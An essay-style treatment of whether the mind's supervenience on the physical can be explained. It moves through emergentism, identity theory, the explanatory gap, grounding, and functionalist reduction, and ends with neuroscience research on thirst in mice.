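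Kim was more favourable to supervenience in 1982, when he thought it gave "one important sense in which the physical determines the mental" and wanted to defend it. Even then he warned that it didn't automatically lead to physicalism, since Moore had believed in the supervenience of the moral without thinking that moral properties were natural. By the late 1990s, when he was also pressing the exclusion argument, he had decided that supervenience states the mind–body problem instead of solving it. He suggested treating theories of mind as competing explanations of why the mental supervenes on the physical.

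In their review of *Mind in a Physical World*, Stark and Chessa (2001) object that Kim conflates the question of why the mental supervenes on the physical at all with the question of why the firing of C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre) goes with pain rather than a tickle or an itch. They point out that a theory might answer one and not the other.

They are right that the questions differ. In the example, one is why the pattern is among the 81 and not the other 2,320, and the other is why it is assignment A. But an explanation of why each arrangement must bring the capacity it does would also explain supervenience, because no cases would be left to explain. A general reason why the same arrangement always brings the same capacity, however, might not help explain why arrangement 3 brings hunger. So Kim's question about C-fibres is the more demanding one.

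### Broad's organisms and Moore's goodness

In *From Supervenience to Superdupervenience* (1993), Terence Horgan tried to work out what physicalists should add to supervenience. He began with the British emergentists, including Samuel Alexander, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad, whose best-known books on emergence appeared in the 1920s.

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad described an emergentist view of living organisms. On this view, an organism consists of the same chemical substances as anything else, without the special ingredient that some biologists of the time thought living things must contain. Two organisms with the same parts in the same arrangement will behave in the same way. But someone who knew everything about how those parts behave separately, or in other combinations, still couldn't work out that the organism would digest and reproduce. Broad contrasted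 this with a clock, whose behaviour we can work out from what we know about springs and wheels in general. For the organism, we would need an additional law about what parts of this kind do in this arrangement, and no other law would explain it.

On this view the behaviour of organisms supervenes on their physical make-up, but the view isn't materialism. Horgan concluded that a materialist must make two claims that an emergentist denies. The first is that physics is causally complete, so the ordinary physical forces between parts account for everything the parts do, even in a special arrangement. The second is that all the basic laws, the ones that nothing else explains, belong to physics. Broad's law is basic, but it is about organisms and so doesn't belong to physics.

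Emergentists had some reason for their view in 1925. Nobody could then explain from physics why atoms combine as they do, so chemical compounds seemed to be good examples of emergence. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, and compounds no longer seemed to be good examples. The emergentists had never denied that a compound's properties supervene on its atoms and their arrangement, but the explanation of how the atoms produce those properties counted against their view.

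A physicalist might try to exclude the emergentist's extra laws, which are only laws of nature, by requiring a stronger kind of necessity. Horgan used Moore's ethics to argue that this isn't enough, because the physicalist must also explain the necessity. Moore thought that if something is good in itself, an exact duplicate of it would have to be good in any circumstances, not merely under the actual laws of nature. He also thought that goodness was a further property that no science could describe. Someone could similarly hold that pain is a nonphysical property that attaches to certain brain states in every possible world. This view satisfies strong supervenience with the strongest kind of necessity, but very few physicalists would accept it.

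### The demand for an explanation

Horgan uses "superdupervenience", a word William Lycan coined, to mean supervenience that we can explain in materialist terms. Horgan thought that anyone who tries to explain supervenience this way faces three questions.

The standpoint question is what an explanation may start from. A materialist can use physical facts and laws, but it isn't obvious what else he may use, or why he may use it. The target question is what he has to explain, and why explaining that would count as explaining supervenience. The resource question is whether the facts he may use are sufficient for the capacity.

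To explain hunger in terms of arrangement 3, a materialist might answer the standpoint question with the physics of arrangement 3 and the fact that by "hunger" we mean a state that makes a creature look for food and stop when it has eaten enough. His target would then be to explain why creatures with arrangement 3 behave this way. (Horgan's example was liquidity, where the target is to explain how a liquid behaves.) Physics may well have the resources to explain the creatures' behaviour. But if hunger is also a matter of how it feels, explaining the behaviour isn't enough, and it is much less clear what he could use to explain the feeling.

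One might try to fill the gap with bridge laws, which connect the terms of one science with those of another. Ernest Nagel, in his influential account of how one science reduces to another, used them to derive the laws of the higher science from those of the lower. For example, we could add to physics the law that whatever has arrangement 3 feels hunger. We could then deduce that a creature feels hunger from the fact that it has arrangement 3.

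But this law only repeats the third row of assignment A. If we use it to explain why arrangement 3 goes with hunger, we can then ask why the law holds. We could derive the whole of assignment A from four laws of this kind, but we could derive each of the other 80 assignments just as easily from its own set of four. So adding the laws leaves us with the laws to explain instead of the pairings.

Bridge laws also raise a problem about whether the physical facts are enough to fix the mental facts. Tim Crane argued that they are not if psychophysical laws are needed as well. A physicalist can accept unexplained laws within physics, since everyone's explanations stop somewhere, but can't so easily accept an unexplained law about hunger. He could instead say that hunger is arrangement 3 and that an identity needs no explanation, though Horgan doubted that identities are exempt.

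The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies on behalf of supervenience. The first is that the mental may depend entirely on the physical in a way that humans can't understand. This is a fair reply to someone who demands an explanation now, but not to Horgan, whose second lesson is about which laws are basic rather than which ones we understand. The second is that we learn something by working out what kind of necessity is involved. If the physical laws alone guarantee that arrangement 3 brings hunger, then they explain it, and if psychophysical laws are also needed, those are part of the explanation. That is true, but we can't observe what kind of necessity is involved. A physicalist and an emergentist who agree about every actual creature will still disagree about this, so the reply doesn't settle their dispute.

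### Accepting the connection as brute

Some philosophers think the demand for an explanation is a mistake. Nick Zangwill argued in *Explaining Supervenience* (1997) that some supervenience relations, moral and mental, are brute and don't need one. He developed the moral case at greater length in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle* (2018).

Zangwill holds that moral properties by their nature depend systematically on natural ones. If one act is wrong, any act exactly like it must also be wrong, because that is the kind of property wrongness is. It would be odd to ask why wrongness has this nature, just as it would be odd to ask why numbers aren't located in space. He compares the question to asking why the fundamental laws of physics are as they are.

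Critics find it mysterious that one act could have any bearing on another act a thousand miles away, or on one that nobody ever performs. Zangwill replies that the acts don't need to influence each other, because a single necessary connection between two properties applies to whatever has them.

Zangwill thinks the sense of mystery comes from a principle associated with David Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If the principle is right, two distinct properties should be able to vary independently, and a necessary link between them is suspicious. Zangwill argues that the principle is false, and gives many counterexamples. A set is distinct from its members, but if the members exist, so must the set. Whatever is scarlet must be red, though scarlet and red are different properties. Nothing can be entirely red and entirely green at the same time. A statue is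 not identical with its clay, but it couldn't exist without some matter.

The examples do seem to refute the principle in its simple form. But they don't show that a necessary connection can be acceptable when nobody can say anything about why it holds. We can say something about the connection between scarlet and red, because being scarlet is one way of being red, and about the connection between a set and its members, because a set is nothing more than a collection of them. Someone who could say something similar about arrangement 3 and hunger would at least partly meet Horgan's demand, and wouldn't need to call the connection brute. Tristram McPherson has defended a weaker principle, that brute necessary connections count against a theory without refuting it. Zangwill thinks the change makes little difference, but it matters for his counterexamples, since a connection we can partly explain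 is no evidence that brute connections don't count against a theory.

There are also reasons to doubt that Zangwill's claim about wrongness applies to hunger or pain. Someone who calls one act wrong and its exact double permissible seems not to understand the word "wrong", so it is plausible that wrongness by its nature depends on other features. Pain seems different, because a dualist who thinks that a physical duplicate of him might feel no pain understands the word "pain", even if he is mistaken. Zangwill also counts the desires and intentions of a nonphysical god among the natural properties on which moral properties might depend. He needn't believe that such a god exists, but if one could exist, then it isn't in the nature of a desire to have a physical basis.

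The defence also answers the general question better than the particular one. Zangwill distinguishes between asking why promise-breaking is wrong and asking why, given that it is wrong, it is necessarily wrong. He answers the second question by combining the fact that promise-breaking is wrong with the general principle that the moral supervenes on the natural. By the same reasoning, if capacities supervene on arrangements and some creature with arrangement 3 feels hunger, then any creature with arrangement 3 must feel it. But this doesn't explain why the first creature feels hunger and not an itch. In the moral case, we can explain the wrongness by saying that someone was relying on the promise, or that breaking it was a kind of deceit. If the link between an arrangement and a feeling is brute, we have no comparable explanation and must accept a separate brute fact for each row of the table.

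Zangwill could accept all this. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and nobody has shown that they can stop only in physics. But a philosopher who lets them stop at the link between arrangement 3 and hunger accepts the kind of law that Broad did, and by Horgan's standard he has given up materialism. In *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*, Thomas Polger says this standard is too strict, and that a theory can include some supervenience of Moore's sort and still count as physicalism. If Polger is right, a physicalist may leave some of these links unexplained, but he still couldn't explain why a thirsty person's brain activity feels like thirst and not like hunger.

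## Whether identity or grounding explains the pairing

An identity theorist can say that hunger is arrangement 3, so there is no pairing to explain. Kim set out this reasoning in 1966, long before he turned against it. He wrote that a correlation between pain and a brain state needs explaining, and that the identity explains it. But asking why the identity holds is nonsense, like asking why Cicero is Tully (two names for the same Roman orator). Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker defended this view in 1999. They said we might explain how one man came to have two names, but not why he is himself.

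Terence Horgan thought this only replaces one mystery with another. Someone who wondered why arrangement 3 goes with hunger, and then learns that hunger is arrangement 3, can still wonder why hunger is arrangement 3 and not arrangement 4. So the identity theorist needs to show that something is wrong with the new question.

### Explaining an identity and finding evidence for it

People often ask "why" when they want evidence. "The Smiths are home, because the lights are on" gives a reason to believe that the Smiths are home, but the lights don't explain why they are there. *Are identities unexplainable?* gives this example and another, in which Commissioner Gordon learns that Bruce Wayne, one of his three suspects, is Batman. If Gordon asks why, a good answer is that only Wayne could afford the gadgets. That is evidence that Wayne and Batman are one man, but it doesn't explain why they are,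 and Block and Stalnaker would say that nothing could.

*Mary Meets Molyneux* (Macdonald, 2004) reports that physicalists commonly say the same about pain. Their usual example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, where "C-fibres" stands in for whatever the right physical state turns out to be. On this view, nobody can explain why pain is the firing of C-fibres, but we may be able to explain why we should believe that it is. *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (Papineau, 2010) describes what the evidence might look like. The firing of C-fibres has the same causes and effects as pain. Bodily damage causes it, and it makes people avoid whatever did the damage.

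Papineau thinks that identities need no explanation because they are necessary. Mark Twain could not have failed to be Samuel Clemens, so on this view there is nothing to explain. But plenty of necessary truths have explanations. A mother can't share five sweets equally between two children without cutting one up, because five isn't divisible by two. *Are identities unexplainable?* argues that even some identities have explanations. For example, two lines have the same direction because they are parallel.

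So it isn't enough to point out that nobody asks why Cicero is Tully. Shani and Choi (2013), in *Type‐Identity Statements and the Explanatory Gap*, accept that such questions probably make no sense about the proper names of individuals. But they argue that the questions do make sense when scientists identify a kind of thing at one theoretical level with a kind at another, as they would if they identified pain with a state of the nervous system.

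### Levine's explanatory gap

The best-known reason for thinking that something is left to explain comes from Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.) Levine compared "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules". Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever expands the mercury in a thermometer, makes some gases rise and gives us sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could do these things, and since our notion of heat contained nothing else, nothing about heat is left to explain.

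Pain has a causal role too, and C-fibres could explain that role. A pin breaks the skin and excites certain nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres make us pull away. But our notion of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to explain why pain feels this way rather than some other way. Levine concluded that the identity makes the way pain feels "merely a brute fact", and he called this lack of explanation the explanatory gap.

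Levine was content to leave the value of the gravitational constant unexplained, having heard that no basic law yields it. He thought the feel of pain was different because only highly organised physical systems have feelings. A materialist can expect some brute facts about fundamental physical quantities, but when something appears only in very complicated systems, he should expect a mechanism that makes it intelligible. Smart had a similar worry about laws that would connect a sensation with billions of neurons.

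The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Suppose we identify pain with the firing of C-fibres, and then meet aliens who behave just as we do when injured. Their nervous systems are hydraulic, and valves open in them where our fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none, or it might be a broader state that a creature is in whenever its C-fibres fire or its valves open. If we knew why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the same explanation applies to the valves. Levine thought that because we don't know this, no evidence could decide between the two identities, but he did not conclude that materialism is false.

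Many philosophers trace the difference between heat and pain to our concepts of them. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue that a physical explanation of a feeling would have to let us deduce the feeling from the physical facts by reasoning alone. They think we could do this for water if we knew all the physical facts and understood "water" to mean the clear liquid in rivers. Block and Stalnaker deny that we could, even for water. In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, Polger notes that some recent arguments against physicalism depend on who is right.

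Papineau thinks the dispute about deduction doesn't matter. Nobody could deduce from physics that today is Tuesday, but we don't find this mysterious. If we accept on ordinary evidence that pain is the firing of C-fibres, we can use facts about C-fibres to explain why pain makes people pull away. He can't find any further fact that we could explain only if we had deduced the identity.

Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, suggests what the further fact might be. He grants that identities need no explaining, and that we may have all the evidence we need that pain is a certain physical state. He still wants to know why we can describe that state as feeling like this. An identity theorist can reply that its feeling like this is the same state under another description. That may be true, but Polcyn objects that we don't understand how it could be, and repeating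 the identity doesn't help.

### Whether identities can explain without being explained

Identity theorists want an identity to explain things, because its explanatory power is a large part of their reason for believing it. They also want it to need no explanation. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, finds a tension between these two wishes. (An explanans is what does the explaining, and an explanandum is what it explains.)

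Kim later charged that identities only redescribe things. Block replied, much as McLaughlin did, that whether we have explained something depends on how we describe it. Suppose physics explains why H₂O molecules form a lattice when they lose enough energy. If we add that water is H₂O, that temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion and that freezing is forming a lattice, we can also explain why water freezes when it cools. On Block's view, we hadn't explained this without these identities, even though the freezing and the forming of the lattice are the same event.

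Morris argues that this reply commits its defenders to explanations they wouldn't want to accept. They say that a man is in pain because his C-fibres are firing and the firing of C-fibres is pain. Here the identity takes us from one description of a fact to another, but an identity can also take us from one identity statement to another. For example, Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne, and Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens, so Mark Twain is Sam Clemens. If the argument about C-fibres explains its conclusion, it is hard to see why this one doesn't. An identity theorist might object that "Mark Twain is Sam Clemens" expresses only the trivial fact that a man is himself. But by that standard "pain is the firing of C-fibres" is also trivial and can't explain anything.

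Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig pressed a similar dilemma against identity theorists, but Morris thinks identity theorists can admit that identities sometimes have explanations, since a good explanation often starts from something that itself has one. Admitting this even helps them against Levine. In later work, Levine said that when people seem to ask why a true identity holds, they are really asking how one thing can have two very different properties. For example, someone might marvel that the grown man in front of him is the little boy he met twenty years ago. So for Levine, if we can sensibly ask why pain is a brain state, that is a sign that the feeling is a further property. But if we can sensibly ask for an explanation of any identity, being able to ask for one here isn't evidence of a further property.

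Morris admits that explanations like the one about Mark Twain are not very deep, which is why they don't help much with the pairing. To explain in this way why pain is the firing of C-fibres, we would need a third description of the same state, and Levine could then ask why a state that fits that description hurts. He could also say that the important difference is that physics gives a satisfying answer when we ask why heat is the motion of molecules, while nobody has given a comparable answer about pain.

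### Papineau's intuition of dualism

Papineau thinks that people keep asking why C-fibres hurt because they don't really believe that pain is the firing of C-fibres, even if they say they do. Philosophers who call themselves materialists write that brain processes "generate" experiences or "give rise to" them. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a different thing from fire, but nobody says that H₂O gives rise to water. The idea of Cicero existing without Tully immediately seems absurd to us, but even materialists have to remind themselves that, on their view, C-fibres can't fire without pain. Papineau says that if we could fully believe the identity, we would see that it leaves nothing unexplained.

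He doubts that we will ever lose the intuition of dualism. He compares it to the feeling that the ground is at rest, which people still have even when they know that the earth is moving.

It is uncertain why we resist identifying some mental states with physical ones. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that infants develop one system for thinking about minds and another for thinking about physical objects, and that this makes us natural dualists. If that were the cause, we would resist identifying any mental state with a physical one. But Papineau thinks that we feel no such resistance about someone's belief that Jack stole the tarts, which needn't feel like anything.

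Papineau suggests that when we think about the experience of seeing red, we often have or imagine that experience. We don't when we think about activity in V4, a visual area of the brain, so the second thought seems to leave the experience out. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the two are distinct, since we can refer to an experience without having it. Pär Sundström objected that thinking of "John's most salient current experience" needn't bring red to mind either, yet nobody resists the idea that John's experience is one of seeing red. Papineau replies that we may imagine red in this case without noticing, and says that more experiments would be useful.

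Papineau also denies that the intuition is evidence for dualism. Few dualists today deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so he thinks they must be epiphenomenalists. But people express their belief in dualism in speech, which is physical, so nonphysical feelings can't be what makes them believe it. They would be just as likely to believe it if it were false. (This argument doesn't work against a dualist who thinks that minds do move matter.)

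This intuition plausibly makes the gap feel deeper than it is, but it is harder to tell whether it accounts for the whole gap. Levine thinks we can imagine pain apart from C-fibres because nobody has explained how one could be the other, whereas Papineau thinks we want an explanation because we already imagine them apart. On either view, people will keep asking why C-fibres hurt. We could compare the two views by finding someone who lacked the intuition and seeing whether she still asked, but Papineau suspects no such person exists.

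Levine's aliens are a difficulty even for someone without the intuition. A person convinced that pain is some physical state would still have to decide whether it is the firing of C-fibres or the broader state that includes the opening of valves. The evidence Papineau describes, that pain and the physical state have the same causes and effects, fits both answers.

### Grounding and its direction

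Philosophers who doubt that thirst is identical with any brain state can use grounding to explain the pairing. They say that a woman's brain state grounds her thirst, meaning that she is thirsty in virtue of being in that state. deRosset (2013), in *Grounding Explanations*, gives the example of Beijing, which has over 14 million inhabitants. This fact depends on more basic facts about where people live, how they act and what their attitudes are. Beijing's having that population consists in these more basic facts, which don't cause it in the way that a rock causes a window to break.

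Supervenience doesn't have the direction that grounding has. A man and the set whose only member is that man can't exist without each other, but the set exists because the man does, not the other way round. Identity has no direction either, since if thirst is a brain state, then that brain state is thirst. Someone who says that a creature's arrangement grounds its thirst is claiming that the creature is thirsty in virtue of that arrangement, which, as assignment C showed, supervenience doesn't imply.

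Grounding theorists don't usually try to define grounding in simpler terms. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, models it on causation instead. When a rock breaks a window, there is a cause, an effect and the laws of nature that link them. Schaffer thinks that grounding likewise involves a ground, a grounded fact and a principle that links them. In his toy example, a person's pain depends on three C-fibres, each of which fires with an intensity from 0 to 5. The principle is that the intensity of the pain is the sum of the three. If the fibres fire at 1, 1 and 5, then

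pain = 1 + 1 + 5 = 7,

which is a moderate pain on a scale that goes up to 15.

We need the principle to work out how much the person hurts, because the same three numbers would also fit an itch, or a pain of 5 if only the strongest fibre counted. So the principle is one possibility among others, as assignment A was among the 81 possible assignments, and we can ask why this principle holds and not another.

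### Whether the grounding is itself brute

Shamik Dasgupta took up this question in *The Possibility of Physicalism* (2014). Suppose that certain brain activity grounds a woman's thirst, and that nothing grounds that fact. Then one of the world's basic facts is partly about thirst, which a physicalist shouldn't accept. The argument comes from Theodore Sider, who wrote that God didn't need to think in terms of cities, smiles or candy when creating the world.

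Dasgupta answers that the connection depends on the essence of the grounded thing, or what it is to be that thing. He adds that facts about essence are "autonomous", meaning they aren't the kind of fact that could have a ground, so looking for one is a mistake.

This is convincing for cities. If a city is a place where many people live close together, once they live there we don't need to explain why there is a city. Whether it is convincing for thirst depends on the essence of thirst. If thirst is a state that makes a creature look for water, we can see how brain activity could ground it, though we may have left out the feeling. If the essence of thirst is a feeling that has some hidden connection with certain brain cells, we don't understand the connection, and calling it autonomous instead of brute makes little difference.

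Schaffer accepts the principles of grounding as basic because he thinks we need them everywhere. He argues that the existence and nature of a water molecule don't follow from its atoms and their bonds, although they seem to, and philosophers often contrast such things with pain for that reason. Mereological nihilists say that there are no composite things, only particles in various arrangements. Their view may be false, but it isn't contradictory, and no microscope could refute it, because three atoms look the same whether or not they compose a molecule.

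So we need a principle that these atoms compose something. We also need principles about what that thing is like, since the bare theory of parts and wholes allows that it "could be a cabbage". Even the rule that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts is a substantive principle, which holds in Newton's physics but not in special relativity. Schaffer concludes that if there are gaps of this kind throughout nature, the one between the brain and pain is no special threat to physicalism.

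Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, and Sassarini, in *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, reply that even if Schaffer is right about molecules, a further gap remains for consciousness. Sassarini points out that a nihilist can still tell from the arrangement of atoms when it is correct, in ordinary conversation, to say that there is a molecule. The nihilist disagrees with others only about whether molecules ultimately exist. But we can't work out from the physical facts even whether it is correct, in ordinary conversation, to say that someone is in pain. A philosopher who denies that feelings ultimately exist still knows that stubbing a toe hurts, but not from physics.

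Sassarini's reply seems right, and it means that a principle linking brains with feelings would have more to explain than one about parts and wholes. Schaffer leaves it to scientists and philosophers to find out what the linking principle is.

Schaffer's view can also look like Broad's emergentism, since both rely on basic principles that don't belong to physics. He defends its claim to be physicalism partly by arguing that it puts the mind on the same footing as chemistry and biology. But this doesn't distinguish him from the emergentists, who thought that chemical compounds and living organisms needed extra laws as well. A better distinction is that Broad's laws affected how an organism's parts behaved, whereas Schaffer's principles needn't change how any particle moves.

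### Wilson's objection

Jessica Wilson, in *No Work for a Theory of Grounding* (2014), objected that grounding is too general to explain anything. Philosophers already had more specific relations, such as identity and the relations of part to whole and of scarlet to red. If we learn only that a woman's brain state grounds her thirst, we still don't know whether the thirst is anything more than the brain state, or whether the thirst can move her arm. Philosophers who disagree about both questions could all accept that the brain state grounds the thirst. Kim had made much the same complaint about supervenience.

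Schaffer's partial reply is that learning that one thing grounds another is like learning that one thing causes another, in that it is important information but calls for an account of how. This is a reasonable defence of having a general word like "grounding". But someone can learn that brain activity grounds thirst without knowing why it does, just as they can learn that opium causes sleep without knowing why.

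A more specific relation may do better. Papineau considers the possibility that pain is the state of having some inner state or other that bodily damage causes and that leads a creature to avoid the damage. If so, we can explain why C-fibre firing accompanies pain in humans by showing that damage makes these fibres fire and that this makes people pull away, without needing a brute principle to link the two. But someone who accepted this account of C-fibres could still doubt that pain is that kind of state, because the description covers what pain does but leaves out that it hurts.

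## Defining a capacity by its causal role

Terence Horgan used liquidity as an example of a supervenience relation that we can explain. A liquid flows, takes the shape of its container, and doesn't spread through the room as a gas would. In water at room temperature, the molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but not strongly enough to hold one another in place, so they slide past each other. That explains why water behaves in these ways.

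To be liquid is to flow, fit a container and stay in it. Once we have explained how the molecules' behaviour makes a substance do these things, we have also explained why it is liquid. The explanation needs only the physics of the molecules and the meaning of "liquid", with no extra law to connect them.

Functionalists try to explain mental states in the same way. Suppose we can define hunger by the eating it leads to, and thirst and itches similarly. In the example with four arrangements and three capacities, we could use physics to work out what creatures with arrangement 3 do. If they look for food and stop when they are full, they are hungry by definition. We could fill in the other rows in the same way, so physics and the definitions together would rule out 80 of the 81 assignments. We could also explain that arrangement 3 goes with hunger and not with an itch because it makes creatures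 eat rather than scratch.

### Functional reduction in three steps

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, turned this idea into a general method of reduction. His example is the gene. The first step is to define the gene by what it does, as whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring. The second is to find what does this, which turned out to be DNA. The third is to explain how DNA does it, which molecular biologists can do by describing how the molecule stores and transmits genetic information.

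The definition in the first step has this general form:

Having E = having some property P such that conditions C₁ … Cₙ cause P, and P causes effects F₁ … Fₘ.

Any property that fits the description is a realiser of E. For pain, the description might be a state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes winces and groans. Kim says that if neural state N fits this description in people, nothing more needs explaining about why pain occurs when N is present. He was only supposing that pain could be defined in this way, and he doubted that it could.

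A bridge law connecting state N with pain would also let us predict that a person in N is in pain, but only because other people in N have been in pain. If pain is defined by its causes and effects, a neuroscientist could predict pain in a kind of creature that nobody had examined before, by working out which of its states have those causes and effects.

Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, argues that a physicalist can't leave out the third step, which is to explain how a material arrangement plays its causal role. If it were a brute fact that DNA passes on characteristics, we would have swapped one unexplained connection for another. He also thinks that such an explanation always depends on the arrangement's parts and how they affect one another. Water expands when it freezes, for example, because at low temperatures the bonds between its molecules hold them in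 a more open structure. A region of the brain can pass on signals because ions move through channels in its cells.

### Lewis's combination lock

David Lewis had used causal roles to argue for the identity theory three decades before Kim's paper. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (Lewis 1966) describes a combination lock on a bicycle chain. All we need to know about the unlocked state is that setting the combination typically causes it, and that it typically causes the lock to open when someone gently pulls it. We may then discover that the lock contains a row of slotted discs, that setting the combination lines up the slots, and that the lock opens at a pull when they are lined up. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

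We don't need to appeal to simplicity to conclude that the lock has one state rather than two that always occur together. Lewis thought the same was true of experiences and brain states. His first premise is that an experience is, by definition, whatever state has certain typical causes and effects. His second is that physical events never need a nonphysical explanation. Wincing and reaching for a glass are physical events, so the states that typically cause them must be physical too, and neural states are the only plausible candidates.

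Smart thought that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. Lewis's first premise rules out epiphenomenalism, because a state with no effects on behaviour can't be an experience. An epiphenomenalist might answer that nonphysical feelings accompany brain states so reliably that they count as causes too. Lewis replied that a machine's "power on" light may always accompany the current, but it doesn't make the motor run. He admitted that nonphysical accompaniments of brain activity might exist and that no evidence could refute them, but he denied that they would be what we call experiences.

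An epiphenomenalist may object that he uses "pain" to mean how pain feels, while Lewis applies the word to something else. So the argument is only as strong as its first premise, which Lewis didn't claim to prove. He thought the behaviourists, who defined mental states as dispositions to behave, were right that the meaning of "pain" is connected with pain's usual causes and effects. But they had trouble with a man who pretends perfectly all his life to be in pain, and with a paralysed man who can't show his pain. Lewis avoided both problems by making pain an inner state that typically causes certain behaviour, since either can occur without the other.

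### Defining several mental states together

A desire such as thirst makes people drink only in combination with their beliefs, and those beliefs don't make them drink without such a desire. So a definition of thirst has to mention belief, and a definition of belief has to mention desires, which looks circular.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, avoids the circle with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they learn what the names mean from the story, since X is whoever did what X does in it. The detective could have told the same story without names by beginning "There are three people such that …". Logicians call this version the Ramsey sentence of the first. If the listeners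 then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

We can treat thirst in the same way, starting from a very small theory. Lack of water causes thirst. Light from a glass of water causes the belief that there is water to drink. Thirst and this belief together cause drinking. If we replace the two mental terms with variables, we get this Ramsey sentence:

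∃x₁ ∃x₂ (lack of water causes x₁ & light from a glass of water causes x₂ & x₁ and x₂ together cause drinking)

The sentence means that there are two states with these causes and effects. It contains no mental words. Following the pattern that Block uses for pain, we can then define being thirsty:

y is thirsty if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ [(lack of water causes x₁ & light from a glass of water causes x₂ & x₁ and x₂ together cause drinking) & y has x₁]

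The belief appears here only as x₂, the state that works together with x₁, so we don't need to understand "belief" beforehand.

A realistic theory would be far longer. Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states are related to stimuli, to behaviour and to one another, and requiring only that most of them be true. If physiologists found the states that play these roles, an identity would follow:

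1. Thirst is the state that plays role R (by definition).
2. Neural state N is the state that plays role R (by physiology).
3. So thirst is N.

Smart had recommended the identity theory for its simplicity, but on this account we deduce each identity from what we already accept. We can also explain why thirst is N, a question that Block and Stalnaker thought made no sense. Thirst is N because N plays the causal role that defines thirst.

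### Finding what plays the role of thirst

As a first attempt, we can define thirst by its familiar causal role, as the state that lack of water causes and that leads to drinking. We then look for something in the brain that plays this role.

One candidate is the activity of certain cells in the subfornical organ, which helps detect the concentration of the blood. These cells become active when an animal is short of water. To show that they also cause drinking, researchers have to switch them on in an animal that doesn't need water. Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker reported doing this with mice in 2015. The mice drank at once. Stimulating a different group of cells in the same structure suppressed drinking.

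*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports a later experiment in which researchers used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into subfornical cells that express the gene Nos1, so that light would activate them. Mice that received the stimulation licked for water 508 times on average (± 68), while control mice licked 3 times (± 1). But when the researchers stimulated the cells for an hour and stopped before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual. In contrast, stimulating hunger neurons beforehand made mice eat more later. The subfornical cells seem to produce drinking only while they are active, so their activity is a better candidate for a bout of thirst than for the standing capacity to become thirsty.

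We cannot yet identify thirst with the activity of these cells alone. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, mice also seek water when researchers stimulate the median preoptic nucleus, which receives signals from the subfornical organ. In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, even well-hydrated mice drank more when researchers activated certain cells in the central amygdala. But making an animal drink is only part of thirst's causal role. A realiser of thirst must also respond to lack of water and subside with drinking, and it may be a pattern of activity across several structures.

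The third step is to explain how the realiser plays its role, and researchers know some of the details. The subfornical organ lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so its cells are well placed to monitor the blood's concentration. Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*, describe how inhibitory cells suppress the cells that drive thirst when the body is short of sodium. Drinking a lot of water then would worsen the shortage by diluting the blood.

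Drinking also ends thirst long before the body has absorbed the water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied this with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but absorbs no water. Activity in its thirst-promoting cells still fell in proportion to how much it drank, and stayed low for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone had no such effect, so water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, so the researchers concluded that animals learn to treat drinking as a sign that their bodies will soon have water.

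So an animal can be short of water without being thirsty, and "lack of water causes thirst" is true only for the most part. It is harder to say whether the learned signal belongs in the definition of thirst. Kim thought that we partly decide which causes and effects define a property, and that the line between these and the rest is vague. Lewis's definitions use only common knowledge, so he would presumably leave the signal out and treat it as a discovery about the state that plays the role.

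These details begin to explain why this brain activity goes with a desire for water and not for food. Concentrated blood starts the activity, which makes the animal drink, and drinking stops it. We learn less from the experiments about how thirst feels. Mice learn to do whatever stops stimulation of the subfornical organ (negative reinforcement), so the state may well be unpleasant. Another review, *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, reports that activity in some neurons is proportional to how unpleasant thirst is. But researchers judge unpleasantness in a mouse by what the mouse does to escape it, and that behaviour is another of the state's effects. According to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, the brain regions behind the conscious signal of having drunk enough are unknown. Finding them would show where to look for the feeling, but wouldn't explain why activity there feels as it does.

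### The role and its realiser

Suppose researchers establish that a certain pattern of activity plays the role of thirst in mice. "Thirst" might then name that activity, the realiser. Or it might name the role state, which is the state of having some activity or other that plays the role. Block compares this with two ways of talking about carburettors. If the carburettor is the thing that mixes petrol and air, it may be one type of object in a Mercedes and another in a Ford. But being a carburettor means doing that job, whatever the object is made of.

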